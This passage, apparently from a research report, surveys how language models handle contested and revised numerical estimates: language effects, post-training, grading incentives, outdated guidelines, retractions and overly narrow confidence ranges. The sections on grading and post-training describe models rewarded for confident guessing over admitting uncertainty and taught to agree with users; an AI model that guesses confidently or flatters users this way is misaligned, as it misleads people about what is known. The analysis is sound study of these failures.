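Even without random sampling, users can get different answers because they use different models. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) compared models on two multiple-choice tests, using fixed prompts and no random sampling. Any two models that scored above 60% gave different answers to between 16% and 38% of the questions on one test, and between 17% and 32% on the other. These gaps must shrink as models improve, because two models that are each right 95% of the time can differ on at most 10% of the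 questions. But a contested estimate has no single right answer for models to converge on, so one model could always answer 67 and another always 73.

Yang and Wang also show that the choice of model can change a scientific result. They had eight models grade children's essays from a trial of a reading programme, then recalculated the programme's effect from each set of grades. The estimates ranged from 0.19 to 0.35, compared with 0.44 from the original human grades.

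### The language of the question

The best-known evidence that an irrelevant feature of a question can change a model's figure comes from an early model, GPT-3.5. In *How User Language Affects Conflict Fatality Estimates in ChatGPT*, Kazenwadel and Steinert (2023) asked it how many people had died in particular airstrikes. Its estimates were 27 ± 11% lower when they asked in the attacker's language than when they asked in the language of the group attacked. The journal version (Steinert and Kazenwadel, 2025), which has the same title, gives the full design and somewhat larger figures.

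The researchers randomly selected 50 Israeli airstrikes on Palestinians and 50 Turkish airstrikes on Kurds from the Uppsala programme's record of violent events. Each question named the attacker, the date and the place. GPT-3.5 itself translated the questions into Hebrew and Arabic for the Israeli airstrikes, and into Turkish and Kurdish for the Turkish ones, and native speakers checked a sample. The researchers asked each question 50 times in each language, at a temperature of 0.6. They first told the model it was an expert in quantitative military history, because it otherwise gave too many vague answers. The test therefore measures which figure the model gives when steered towards giving one, and cannot show whether it would otherwise have offered a range.

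In the journal version, the estimates were 34 ± 11% lower in Hebrew than in Arabic, and 33 ± 12% lower in Turkish than in Kurdish. Each percentage is the difference divided by the average of the two languages' estimates. If the Arabic answer is 20 deaths, a 34% difference puts the Hebrew answer at about 14, which is 29% lower. Counting denials and answers about some other event as zero deaths would raise the difference above 50%. GPT-3.5 gave such answers far more often in the attacker's language, and never in Kurdish. When asked in Turkish about a Turkish airstrike, it often described Kurdish militants killing 13 Turkish captives in a cave.

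The researchers checked Arabic news from the days after each strike and found that its death tolls matched the Uppsala record. The model's Arabic figures were significantly higher than both, so inflated press reports do not seem to explain them. They argue that GPT-3.5 could not connect a particular strike with its own death toll, so it gave figures from more famous attacks or running totals for a whole war. Deadly attacks receive heavy coverage in the victims' language, which makes the mistaken figures larger in that language. They found a Turkish-language news report with a death toll for only one of the 50 Turkish strikes.

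The study is therefore weaker evidence about contested estimates than its headline suggests. The language of the question changed the answer, but mostly because the model confused different events, and the study does not show that Hebrew speakers received one side's published figure and Arabic speakers the other's. Steinert and Kazenwadel repeated the test with GPT-4 on ten strikes from each conflict and found the same pattern, though GPT-4 gave fewer exact figures. No one else seems to have repeated the test on a current model, so the percentages are evidence only about older models.

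In a related task, recent models' answers still vary with the language of the question. In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models in twelve languages who had made 21 disputed inventions and discoveries, and collected about 75,900 answers. Answers in Russian named Alexander Popov as an inventor of radio 85% of the time, 37 percentage points more often than answers in other languages. Nearly every answer about radio, in every language, also named Guglielmo Marconi.

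Across all the disputes, asking in a claimant's language multiplied the odds of naming that person by 1.80. A claimant otherwise named in half the answers would be named in 64% of them. Answers in the claimant's language were slightly shorter than the rest, so longer answers do not explain the effect.

But only 4.6% of the answers presented one person as the undisputed inventor. The rest named a rival or said that people dispute the credit. In these models, language mostly affected which other people were named in answers that acknowledged a dispute. If the same is true for numerical estimates, a current model might mention the Hubble tension in every language but list different measurements. Nobody appears to have tested this. The inventor disputes are also famous, and the models may do worse on obscure ones.

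Studies of other historical questions also found that a model's answers can depend on the language used. *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History* (2025) found nearly the same answers in every language about Ottoman rule and about the Holocaust in Romania. On a statement about the dictator Ceaușescu, however, the Russian answers' agreement with the overall consensus was only 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. *High-Risk Memories?* (2026) tested several chatbots on wartime atrocities in Ukraine and found that Google's Bard, since renamed, was almost twice as likely to be inaccurate in Russian as in Ukrainian or English.

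### How post-training can favour one figure

Post-training can turn a split of 60 to 40 into something close to a single answer, even if nobody involved has a view on cosmology. In one common method, training makes answers with high scores from raters or automatic checks more likely, while a penalty keeps the model from changing too much. The ideal result of this process is

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(score / β)

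where β is the strength of the penalty. A small β lets the scores change the model a lot.

Suppose raters slightly prefer answers that sound familiar, and these are the answers to which the model already gives high probability. If the score equals β times the logarithm of the old probability, the new probabilities are proportional to the squares of the old ones, and a 60 to 40 split becomes 69 to 31. If the preference is four times as strong, they are proportional to the fifth powers, and the split becomes 88 to 12. Lowering the sampling temperature would sharpen the probabilities in the same way, but here training has made the change part of the model.

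Raters' preference for confident text affects whether a model gives one figure or both. Suppose that before post-training the model answers "67" 57% of the time and "73" 38% of the time, and gives both figures with their methods in the remaining 5%. With β = 0.5, post-training cuts the share of two-figure answers to 0.7% if raters score them one point lower than the others, and raises it to 74% if raters score them two points higher. The training method does not favour single figures, so the outcome depends on what raters reward and whether they notice that a confident answer has left out half the evidence.

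These examples assume preferences and do not measure them. Guey and colleagues found that answers from eleven finished products acknowledged rival claims more than 95% of the time, which suggests that post-training does not remove every dispute from a model's answers. Post-training can also teach a model to agree with its user, which can lead it to favour one figure for a different reason.

### What right-or-wrong grading rewards

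Many scores in training and testing come from checking a model's answers against an answer key. Kalai and his co-authors argue that this encourages guessing, because most such scoring gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 60% sure the answer is 67 would average 0.6 points by answering and zero by abstaining, and even at 1% it would average more by guessing.

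The journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors, but o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy.

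Their remedy is to subtract points for errors and to state the penalty in the question. The tester chooses a threshold t, the confidence above which a model should answer, and sets the penalty at t/(1 − t). A model with a probability p of being right then expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

points from answering. This is positive only if p is greater than t, so the model gains by answering when its confidence exceeds the threshold and loses when it doesn't. For a model that is 60% sure:

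| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Expected score if it answers | Score for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | 0 |

Kalai and his co-authors tested these four thresholds on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models abstained more often as the stated penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four still scored below zero, so each would have scored better by abstaining on every question. All four models now have successors, and the result may not hold for the newer models.

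The experiment also tested a simple way to reduce errors, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. Under ordinary grading this reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer who wanted a high score would have had no reason to use it. When the question stated the penalty for a wrong answer, the method scored higher than the plain model at every penalty level. At a penalty of zero, where abstaining earns nothing, the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

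Suppose a model answers a contested question with 67 60% of the time and 73 40% of the time. Under this check, its two answers would differ 48% of the time, and the output would be "I don't know". The output would be 67 in another 36% of cases and 73 in the remaining 16%. It would never mention that there are two credible figures, even when the two answers included both.

Sources disagree somewhat about how much harm the grading does. The summary of *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk by Kalai's co-author Vempala, states that post-training which treats "I don't know" like an error destroys calibration. According to the *Nature* article, a model that has only learned to predict text can be expected to be calibrated, but a good finished model should not be calibrated in this sense, because it should no longer produce the errors that its uncertainty would imply. The experiment supports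 the claim that the usual scores reward guessing, but it did not involve retraining any model under the new rules. The claim that these scores caused the guessing in today's products rests mainly on argument.

### When the key has one figure

Penalties for errors address a model's own ignorance, but a model that knows both figures for the Hubble constant should give both, and it may get no credit for this if the answer key has only one. Suppose the key has 67.4 and the model answers that the CMB gives about 67 and the distance ladder about 73. A lenient grader might accept this because it includes the key's figure, while a strict one would mark it wrong because the model did not commit to one figure. If the grader is strict and there is no penalty for errors, the answer scores zero, the same as a made-up figure, while "67" alone gets full marks. With a penalty of 3 it scores −3, so a rule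 intended to reward honesty gives the most informative answer a lower score than no answer.

The 60% in the calculation also means something different for the Hubble constant. It is the chance that the person who wrote the answer key chose 67, whereas for a birthday it is the chance that the model has the date right. Even a model that knew the literature perfectly could learn from such grading to predict which figures quiz writers choose.

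The problem has turned up in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which estimates the size of models by testing their factual knowledge. The test takes its answers from Wikidata, a public database, and an audit found questions for which the database "picks one answer where reasonable models will give a different one". For example, Wikidata listed Loaita Cay, a small island in the South China Sea, under Vietnam, although China and the Philippines also claim it. The audit's remedies were to drop such a question or to keep the database's answer with a caveat. When an institution has three founders, the grader accepts any of them, but that rule would still give full marks to a bare "73".

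### Rewards for stated confidence

Another approach asks the model to state its confidence along with its answer and rewards it for being accurate about both. One version gives a point for a right answer and subtracts the squared difference between the stated confidence q and the result, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the real chance of being right is p, the expected reward is

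p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the model's expected score is 0.2 when it claims certainty and 0.36 when it states 60% confidence. No other stated confidence gives a higher expected score. Under ordinary grading, stated confidence doesn't affect the score, so training doesn't reward the model for stating it accurately.

This reward still favours a single figure. When the stated confidence is accurate, the expected reward simplifies to p². For a model with the 60 to 40 split, that is 0.36 for answering 67 and 0.16 for answering 73, so it should always answer "67, with 60% confidence". That is better than a bare "67" because the user learns that something is uncertain, but the user doesn't learn that the other 40% belongs to a rival measurement, and could easily read the 60% as the chance that the universe expands at that rate. To get an answer with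 both figures and their methods, a developer would have to reward that answer directly.

A more ambitious proposal is to add a score for consistency between answers to related questions. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), who propose this in *Position*, point out that most training scores each answer alone, which makes some faults hard or impossible to see. For two wordings of the same question, the consistency score might be 0 if the answers agree and −1 if they don't. They would keep an ordinary accuracy score as well, since a model could otherwise get full marks for consistency by giving everyone the same useless reply.

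A model that always answered "73" for the Hubble constant would pass a test of whether its answer stays the same when the question is reworded, so a better rule would link different questions. If a model answers 67 when asked about the CMB and 73 when asked about the distance ladder, it should not answer a general question as if only one of those measurements existed. Pres and colleagues allow for rules of this kind, in which a change in the question requires a matching change in the answer. They argue for training models with such rules but do not test this on disputed figures.

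## Revised findings and the persistence of old values

The ratio of bacteria to human cells in the body is a revised estimate whose arithmetic is easy to follow. The old calculation assumed about 1,000 grams of gut contents with 100 billion bacteria per gram, for a total of 100 trillion bacteria. It compared this total with 10 trillion human cells. Sender, Fuchs and Milo noted that nearly all of these bacteria live in the colon, which holds only about 410 grams. At 92 billion bacteria per gram, that makes 38 trillion. They also counted human cells type by type and got 30 trillion, most of them red blood cells.

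Old: 100 trillion / 10 trillion = 10

New: 38 trillion / 30 trillion ≈ 1.3

A model trained today has read both ratios, and has probably read the wrong one more often.

### Why an old value lasts

Suppose 100 passages a year mentioned the ratio from 1976 to 2015, all giving ten to one, and another 100 a year mentioned it from 2016 to 2025, with 80 giving the new figure and 20 the old one. The training text then contains 4,200 passages with the old ratio and 800 with the new one, so training pushes the probability of the new ratio towards 16%. At that rate, the new ratio would take about 67 years from the start of 2016 to appear as often as the old one. The growth of the web helps the new figure because recent years supply more text, but articles that correct the old figure usually repeat it too.

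There is some direct evidence of this head start. Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, searched the public training text of OLMo 2, an open model, for the titles of medical reviews by Cochrane, which summarises the evidence on treatments. The oldest reviews had the most mentions on average, and the number fell almost steadily for reviews from later years.

Training also stops at a fixed date, the cut-off, and a model can give a value published later only if a search supplies it. Anthropic gives 30 June 2026 as the cut-off for Claude Opus 5.5, so that model could have learned the South Pole Telescope value of April 2026. The cut-off doesn't explain errors about the cell ratio, because that estimate was revised a decade ago.

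In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested models on 721 multiple-choice questions about changes in clinical guidelines. Each question offered the current recommendation, the outdated one, two wrong options and "I don't know". The more recent the guideline, the less often models chose the current recommendation, even for guidelines from well before the training cut-off. This decline was gradual, whereas accuracy should have dropped sharply at the cut-off if the cut-off were the main cause of outdated answers. Guan and colleagues suggest that newer guidance appears less often in training text, while older guidelines have collected more citations. In their main test, GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7% of the time and the outdated one 15.1%.

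In *norregel*, Nicolaysen (2026) tried to isolate the effect of the cut-off by asking models for amounts, percentages and age limits in Norwegian law at stated dates. Outdated answers were 17.8 percentage points more common for values that took effect after a model's cut-off. But a wrong answer is more likely to match an old value by chance when a figure has had many old values. When Nicolaysen counted only the most recent different value as outdated, the difference shrank to 3.9 points, with a 95% interval from −3.6 to 12.7. He does not regard the larger result as robust.

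### Three ways to miss a revision

A model may not have learned the revised value, so no rewording of the question will produce it. It may have learned the new value and still answer with the old one. For example, it might answer "about 1.3" when someone asks what the 2016 recount found, and "ten to one" when someone asks how many bacteria live in the body. It may also mix the old and new figures. A model that combined the old 100 trillion bacteria with the new 30 trillion human cells would report a ratio of 3.3, which matches neither estimate.

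These failures have different remedies, but a single answer often doesn't show which one occurred. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) sorts answers by whether they name the current holder of a position, a past holder or someone who never held it. This sorting identifies outdated answers but doesn't show whether the model had also learned the current one.

*Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) tests for this directly, using 8,746 changes of office holder and four small models trained only to predict text. It counts a case as a conflict when the model favours the older name even though the newer one is stored and a suitable prompt can elicit it. *ViAdminShift* (2026) reports such conflicts in 4.1–10.3% of the changes the researchers kept for analysis. Putting a date before the question recovered the newer name in 61–81% of the conflicts, and altering the internal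 values of a single layer flipped the answer in 72–85%.

Adding "as of October 2026" to a question is an easy precaution, though nobody seems to have tested it on revised scientific figures in finished chat models. Automatic methods for spotting these conflicts are barely better than guessing, so a product could not easily add the date only where it helps. Multiple-choice results like those of Guan and colleagues may also be too optimistic. *ViAdminShift* cites earlier work in which models often picked the current answer from a list but wrote an outdated one in free text.

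The best recent evidence on numbers comes from Nicolaysen's first run, which included a current model. The table gives shares of 880 answers. "Outdated" means the answer matched an earlier value of the same provision.

| Model | Correct | Outdated | Otherwise wrong | Unreadable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46.7% | 6.5% | 46.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.2% | 6.5% | 40.9% | 12.4% |

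Of the 408 otherwise wrong answers from Opus 5.5, 359 matched no value in the recorded history. Some of these may be values older than the record, but they still outnumber the outdated answers by about six to one. For obscure figures, then, failing to learn the number seems to be a much bigger problem than favoring an old one. Results could well differ for a famous figure like the cell ratio, because its old value appears thousands of times in the models' training data. Norwegian rates also change by state decision, so the test provides little evidence about how models treat a measurement that later work has overturned.

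### Medical reviews whose verdict changed

Vladika and colleagues built a test from revisions in medical evidence. They collected the abstracts of Cochrane reviews from 2000 to January 2024 and had GPT-4o mini turn each review's objectives into a question and label the conclusion as "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". This produced 16,501 questions with answers. Cochrane had reviewed 1,535 of the research questions more than once, and the verdict had changed for 512. Two annotators, one of them a physician, checked and corrected the labels of all 512.

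One of these questions is whether long-term antibiotics help prevent repeated urinary tract infections in children. In 2011 the reviewers wanted larger and better trials before drawing a conclusion. By 2019 they had concluded that the drugs may reduce the risk, though the benefit may be small and bacterial resistance is a concern. The label therefore changed from "not enough information" to "supported".

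The researchers put the questions to eight models without any supporting documents, then graded the same answers twice, against the old labels and against the new ones. The grade was the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. For a given label, precision is the share of the model's uses of it that are right, and recall is the share of the questions with that label that the model gets right:

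F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose 160 questions have the label "not enough information", and a model gives that answer 100 times and is right 60 times. Its precision is 0.6, its recall is 0.375 and its F1 is 0.46. The final score averages the F1 scores of the three labels, so each label counts equally. In the table, F1 runs from 0 to 100, and a negative difference means the model matched the old verdicts better.

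| Model | F1, old labels | F1, new labels | Difference | Answers with the old verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.1 | 31.1 | −3.0 | 39.4% |
| Mistral 24B | 33.9 | 33.7 | −0.2 | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.7 | 34.1 | +7.4 | 32.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 30.8 | 26.0 | −4.8 | 35.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33.9 | 32.2 | −1.7 | 40.6% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 29.3 | 33.2 | +3.9 | 32.0% |
| PMC-LLaMA 13B | 35.9 | 33.1 | −2.8 | 37.3% |
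| BioMistral 7B | 36.3 | 35.3 | −1.0 | 37.1% |

(For OLMo 2 and BioMistral the paper prints differences of +2.9 and −1.5, which don't match its own scores.)

Six of the eight models did better on the old verdicts, but the scores are very low. Random guessing would get an F1 of about 33 on either set of labels and would give the old verdict a third of the time.

The difference between the scores is also only a proxy for outdated knowledge, as Vladika and colleagues acknowledge, because a model can pick the old label through faulty reasoning. The mix of labels also affects the difference. "Not enough information" was the old verdict for 237 questions and the new verdict for 160. A model that gave this answer to every question would have a difference of −5.2 without any medical knowledge, and one that always answered "supported" would have +4.8. Every difference in the table except Llama's lies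 between those two values, so a tendency to favor either answer could produce most of them.

The models' explanations are better evidence. The researchers read many of them and found that the most common reason for a wrong label was an outdated reference. Many of the cited reviews were a decade old. All eight models are now old too, so the scores describe the problem as it stood in 2024 and early 2025.

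### When the model has the update in front of it

A model that doesn't know about a revision can be given it. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, tested how well this works. Their test, ChronoEvo, covers 1,709 changes between successive versions of clinical guidelines, such as a new dose, a narrower group of patients or a withdrawn treatment. GPT-5 extracted the changes and checked them in a separate step.

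The study had three conditions. In the first, the model received the old recommendation and the supporting evidence from the new guideline, and the prompt asked it to update the recommendation. In the second, it received only the old recommendation, and in the third, only the clinical topic. The main results, for 14 models, come from the first condition. GPT-5 judged whether each response recognised the change, was clinically correct, and fully incorporated every clinically important part of the change.

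| Model | Recognised | Clinically correct | Fully incorporated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.4% | 74.0% | 50.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Phi-4 | 93.9% | 84.6% | 67.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97.2% | 89.2% | 75.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did best, but it still omitted or distorted part of more than one in five revisions, even when given the update. The prompt stated that there was something to update, which makes the high recognition rates less impressive. Larger models within a family scored better overall, but the gap between recognizing a revision and fully incorporating it did not narrow significantly.

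Old values persist in only a minority of these failures. Qwen3-4B, the model Zeng and colleagues studied in most detail, did not fully incorporate 41.5% of the revisions. Only 5.9% of its responses kept outdated content, and 4.5% mixed incompatible parts of the old and new guidance. Even if no response had both of these faults, about three quarters of the incomplete answers had a different one, such as a missing condition.

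Outdated content remained most often when the strength or certainty of a recommendation had changed, for example from "doctors should offer the drug" to "doctors may consider it". Qwen3-4B kept outdated content in 10.7% of these cases, compared with 3.0% when the new guideline had added a recommendation. After adjustment for text length and other features, the odds were 4.4 times as high (interval 1.8 to 10.5). The comparison is slightly unfair because an added recommendation has no earlier version to keep, and each percentage represents only about 16 responses. The result is still relevant to contested estimates, because a new study often leaves the central value unchanged but alters how sure scientists are of it.

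Two physicians checked 300 responses without seeing GPT-5's verdicts. They judged that 277 recognised the revision, 238 were clinically correct and 156 fully incorporated the change. Of the 144 incomplete responses, 61 were clinically wrong. The other 83 left something out but were consistent with the new guidance, so "not fully incorporated" often sounds more serious than it is. GPT-5 was somewhat more lenient, accepting 57.3% of the same responses as complete, compared with the physicians' 52.0%. The sample deliberately overrepresented some kinds of change, so these rates don't apply to the whole set.

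Zeng and colleagues also told Qwen3-4B explicitly to put the new evidence ahead of the old recommendation. Outdated content fell from 5.9% to 4.3% of responses, mixtures fell from 4.5% to 2.7%, and clinical correctness rose from 80.2% to 82.6%. Full incorporation rose only from 58.5% to 59.3%, which could be chance. The instruction helped the model drop old material but did not get it to include conditions it had missed.

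Few of these recommendations resemble a single number such as the cell ratio. The closest are the 116 changed thresholds and 152 changed doses or schedules. Full incorporation ranged from 41.1% for replaced recommendations to 72.0% for removed ones, with changed thresholds and changed doses or schedules in between. A ratio has fewer details to leave out than a dosing rule, so a model given the new ratio should do better. An estimate that depends on a population, a method and a date is more like the guideline recommendations.

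### Retracted papers

Retractions are a harder case because the journal withdraws a result, usually without replacing it. In *Does ChatGPT ignore article retractions and other reliability concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and Katsirea (2025) had ChatGPT 4o-mini assess the quality of 217 retracted or otherwise suspect articles 30 times each. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error.

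That could mean that the model had no information about the retractions, or that it had the information and left it out. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, therefore asked three other models directly, without web access, whether 161 retracted articles had been retracted. The articles had all attracted wide attention, and their journals had retracted them at least nine months before the models' cut-offs. GPT OSS 120B identified 18% of them as retracted, Gemma 3 27B 16% and DeepSeek R1 70B 12%. All three models missed the same 125 articles.

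When given an article's title and abstract, the models wrongly said that an unretracted article had been retracted in only about one in 1,700 answers, so they were not guessing. But the reasons they gave for real retractions were usually wrong, and they often justified "not retracted" by noting that the abstract mentioned no retraction. Thelwall suggests that a model may have been trained on text about a retraction without linking that information to the article's title and abstract.

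Public chatbots did better, though not well. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) tested nine free tools in mid-2025 on 15 retracted papers. Each tool had to give an overview of the topic, list relevant articles, summarise the paper, say whether it had been retracted and explain why. ChatGPT 5 got all five right for 8 of the 15 papers. Three tools built for research (SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus) never did. Labenbacher and colleagues suspect that several of these tools rely on fixed databases that miss recent retractions. They also marked words like "controversial" as wrong, which was strict but sensible because a reader could not infer a retraction from them.

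Chatbots asked to check a reference list for retractions can also wrongly flag intact papers. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a test in which Konradin Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of retracted and intact papers by Joachim Boldt, a researcher with many retractions, along with papers by other people named J. Boldt. On average, the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers. They wrongly flagged almost 18% of Joachim Boldt's intact papers, compared with about 4.5% of the other authors' papers, so his reputation seems to have influenced the answers. When the researchers repeated the test three months later, some answers had changed to hedges such as "worth double-checking", which Metze considers useless in practice.

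### What search changes

Search helps when a model does not know about a revision, though the measured gains vary widely. When Vladika and colleagues gave the five models they tested the abstract of the first result from PubMed, a medical database, F1 on the new labels rose by 3 to 16 points. The best score was only 42.2. The search was crude, since the top result might not be the latest review, or a review at all.

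Guan and colleagues gave models research tools and got mixed results. GPT-5's accuracy on current guidelines rose from 79.7% to 85.3% with one set of tools but fell to 76.6% with another. In one failure they describe, the model found the correct guideline but answered wrongly after a web search added other documents. Old pages stay online, and a search can return them alongside the correction. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) likewise reports that outdated passages in the input make models more likely to give obsolete answers.

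Current products search more persistently than these systems did, and no published test seems to measure how often they give an outdated scientific figure. ChronoEvo suggests that some errors will remain even when search finds the right page, because even the best model it tested sometimes mishandled an update that was already in its input.

### How to mention both figures

A good answer about the ratio of bacteria to human cells would be: "The body contains about 38 trillion bacteria and 30 trillion human cells, so the numbers are roughly equal. The popular figure of ten to one came from a rough calculation in the 1970s, and a 2016 recount replaced it." This answer gives the new figure first, then mentions the old one because the user has probably heard it and might otherwise think the model had made a mistake. Calling the old figure "another estimate" would create the false balance described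 earlier.

*Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes a score for AI research systems that follows the same principle. The score is one minus the share of supporting citations that rely on retracted work without a warning, so a system with 2 such citations out of 20 scores 0.9. Mentioning a retraction as part of the history does not lower the score. Because retractions are rare, a system that ignored them completely would often score about 0.998 on ordinary topics, so the score is informative only where retractions are common. A test of revised figures should likewise consist of quantities whose accepted value has changed.

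The dates in such an answer need checking, because models are poor at dating changes. Guan and colleagues asked models whether they agreed with an old and a new recommendation as of each year from 2000 to 2026. GPT-5 switched from one to the other at the right time in under 4% of cases. When a question asked what an earlier guideline had said, the models' accuracy was only 25–54% of their accuracy on current guidelines. A user who asks what textbooks said in 1990 needs the old ratio, with its date, and a model that has learned only the correction would answer incorrectly.

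## Numerical ranges and how often they are too narrow

A user can ask a chat model for a range, for example "Give a 90% range for the Hubble constant." In tests on questions with known answers, these ranges usually contain the correct value far less often than the stated confidence implies.

### Ways to get a range

The simplest way to get a range from a model is to ask for one. The model writes the two ends one token at a time, like the rest of its answer. If it gives a range of 67 to 73, those ends need not match the probabilities it would give to 67 and 73 if asked for a single figure. Some models also offer ranges unprompted. When Qin and Andriushchenko asked GPT-5.1 for Montreal's population in 2027, it gave 4.76 million with a "plausible range" of 4.52 to 4.96 million, but no confidence level.

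A tester can also ask for a whole distribution. In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) had models either choose a type of curve and set its centre and spread, or give five percentiles from the 5th to the 95th. The format made little difference to the results. In a study of anchoring, Jhang instead asked for several weighted estimates.

A tester can also fix the width of the range and ask the model how likely it is to contain the true value. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), when answers up to 20 years off counted as correct, models reported an average confidence of 80.5%, but 92.0% of their answers were correct. On the harder version of the task, with the narrowest margin, they reported 34.2%, which was higher than their accuracy.

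Another method is to ask for a single figure many times and take quantiles of the answers. For a 90% range, the tester sorts the answers and cuts off the lowest 5% and the highest 5%. If a model answers 67 in 60% of samples and 73 in the rest, the range is 67 to 73, which is close to the published disagreement. If post-training has sharpened the split to 97% and 3%, the range is 67 to 67, even though the model has learned both figures. The range also depends on the sampling temperature, and at temperature zero it always has zero width. Matta and colleagues point out that the spread of sampled answers matches a model's belief only if the model gives each answer with the same probability that it assigns to that answer being right.

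Some providers also let users read the probabilities of the most likely tokens. Epstein and colleagues did this for questions whose answers are whole numbers. They rescaled the probabilities to add up to 1, then added numbers to a set, starting with the most probable, until their total probability passed the target. The lowest and highest numbers in the set gave the range. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 50% to 67, 30% to 73, 12% to 70, 5% to 68 and 3% to 50. The 90% range is 67 to 73, but the 99% range is 50 to 73, because the set must now include 50, a value that no recent measurement supports.

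All of these methods measure a property of the model that training ties to how often people repeated a figure. The result will match the published range only if the training text happened to cover the dispute in proportion. *Distribird* (2026) instead searches the scientific literature, weights each source by relevance and fits a distribution to the published values. This is much closer to what a user asking about a contested estimate needs, although a fitted curve with one peak could still put the most probable Hubble constant near 70, between the two main groups of measurements.

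### FermiEval

Epstein and colleagues published the FermiEval test in October 2025. It uses "Fermi questions" from a school science competition, which ask for a rough estimate of something that few people have looked up. The answer key gives every answer as a power of ten, such as 10¹³ (10 trillion) for the number of pennies that would cover Pennsylvania. The test has 500 questions for training and 500 for testing.

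The models had to give each range as two whole-number exponents, so "12 to 14" means between 10¹² and 10¹⁴. The researchers asked for ranges at 90%, 95%, 99% and 99.8% confidence. The coverage of about 65% mentioned earlier for 99% ranges is an average across the models. The table gives the results for GPT-4o-mini, the only model whose provider made enough token probabilities available.

| Confidence requested | Coverage when asked for a range | Coverage from token probabilities |
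|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% |
| 95% | 59% | 89% |
| 99% | 64% | 90% |

With 500 questions, each figure has a standard error of about two percentage points, so the dip at 95% probably means little. It is more striking that coverage stayed almost flat. For a bell curve, the 99% range should be 57% wider than the 90% range, and GPT-4o-mini evidently did not widen its ranges nearly enough. Epstein and colleagues conclude that models struggle to distinguish between rare events of different sizes. The format may have contributed, because the smallest possible widening moves one end of the range by a factor of ten.

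Ranges derived from the model's token probabilities had higher coverage at every level than its written ranges, which suggests that the probabilities reflected more uncertainty. They were also wider, and the interval score, which penalises width as well as misses, worsened from 27.9 to 33.3 at the 90% level but improved from 237.6 to 191.0 at the 99% level.

### A slice of the distribution

Epstein and colleagues propose that coverage is flat because a model has a wide distribution for the answer but uses only a slice of it each time. The slice always contains the same share of the total probability, β, but its position varies at random. The model then computes its range as if the slice were the whole distribution.

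If the full distribution is accurate, the coverage is easy to work out. A model that gives the middle 99% of a slice covers 0.99 × β of the whole distribution. With β = 0.65, the coverage would be

- 0.90 × 0.65 = 58.5% for 90% ranges
- 0.99 × 0.65 = 64.4% for 99% ranges
- 0.998 × 0.65 = 64.9% for 99.8% ranges

Under this hypothesis, coverage cannot exceed 65%, however high a confidence level is requested. These values are close to the measured ones, but β came from the same data, so the match is weak support for the hypothesis.

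The hypothesis also implies a remedy, which is to ask for the range many times and combine the ends. Suppose β is 0.65 and the tester wants a 90% range. Depending on the slice, the lower end of an answer falls anywhere from the 3.25th to the 38.25th percentile of the full distribution. The average lower end is near the 21st percentile, which is much too high. But the value that only 5% of the lower ends fall below is at

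3.25 + 0.05 × 35 = 5.0

so it is the 5th percentile, exactly where the lower end of a 90% range belongs. The same calculation works for the upper ends. Epstein and colleagues prove that the result holds for any size of slice, so the tester doesn't need to know β. They report no experiment with this remedy.

A simple check is to repeat the question and see whether the ranges change. If a model gives the same narrow range every time, it can't be basing the range on a random sample, and asking again won't help. The model may instead have learned what a typical range looks like and write one of about that width whatever confidence level the user requests.

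FermiEval is also limited because it tested small, cheap models that have since been superseded: GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and a Grok model listed as Grok-3-mini in the text but Grok-4-fast in the results table. Another limit is that its questions are not contested. Nobody disputes the number of pennies in print, so a range that misses it shows that the model misjudged its own knowledge. The test doesn't measure whether a model's range for the Hubble constant would contain both 67 and 73.

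### Widening the ranges afterwards

If a model's ranges are too narrow by a consistent amount, a tester can measure the shortfall and widen the ranges to match. Conformal adjustment does this and doesn't require knowing why the ranges are too narrow.

Suppose a model has given 80% ranges for nine percentages whose correct values are known. For each range, the tester records how far the correct value lies outside it. If the value is inside, the tester records the distance to the nearest end as a negative number. In order, the nine results are

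−4, −3, −2, −1, 1, 2, 4, 6, 10

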